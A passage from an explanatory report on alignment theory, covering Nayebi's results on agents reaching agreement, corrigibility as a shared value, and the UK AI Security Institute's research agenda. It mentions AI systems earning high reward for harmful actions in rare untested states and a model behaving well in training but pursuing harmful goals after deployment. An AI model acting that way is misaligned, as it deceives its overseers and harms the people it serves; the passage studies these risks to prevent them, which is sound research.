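$$MN^2\big(D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\nu$ measures how much the agents' initial beliefs differ. Nayebi also considers agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. If those beliefs differ only about events with a probability of one in a million, the agents may need on the order of a million samples to discover the difference. In a large enough world, they will therefore miss some rare states in which an AI system gets a high reward for doing something harmful. Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous, instead of trying to cover everything equally.

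Nayebi suggests corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, as one small set of values that people could agree on. This would reduce the number of objectives, but the system would still need the right concepts of "correct" and "switch off". The theorems do not account for the effort of learning such concepts, because they assume that all agents describe the world with the same set of states. In practice, agents with different concepts would first have to find a way to translate between them.

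### What the UK AI Security Institute asks for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, includes these questions in its research agenda. According to AISI's *Learning Theory*, inductive biases could in the worst case lead to a model that behaves well throughout training but pursues harmful goals after deployment. AISI wants researchers to identify which choices of architecture, data and training method make helpful or deceptive behaviour more likely.

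In its agenda, AISI asks for theories that predict failures, since most current explanations only describe a shortcut after someone has found it. Its suggestions include finding the simplest artificial settings in which a harmful generalisation is the most probable one, and testing whether complexity measures such as the local learning coefficient can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. AISI also asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during further training, and whether that rate has a provable upper limit.

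Many theoretical guarantees apply to ideal learners that consider every possible program and prefer the shortest, which no real computer can do. AISI, drawing on Kosoy's programme, asks for a language of hypotheses that keeps a preference for short descriptions but lets a learner plan optimally in time polynomial in the description length. The hypotheses would also have to be rich enough to describe the world AI systems act in.
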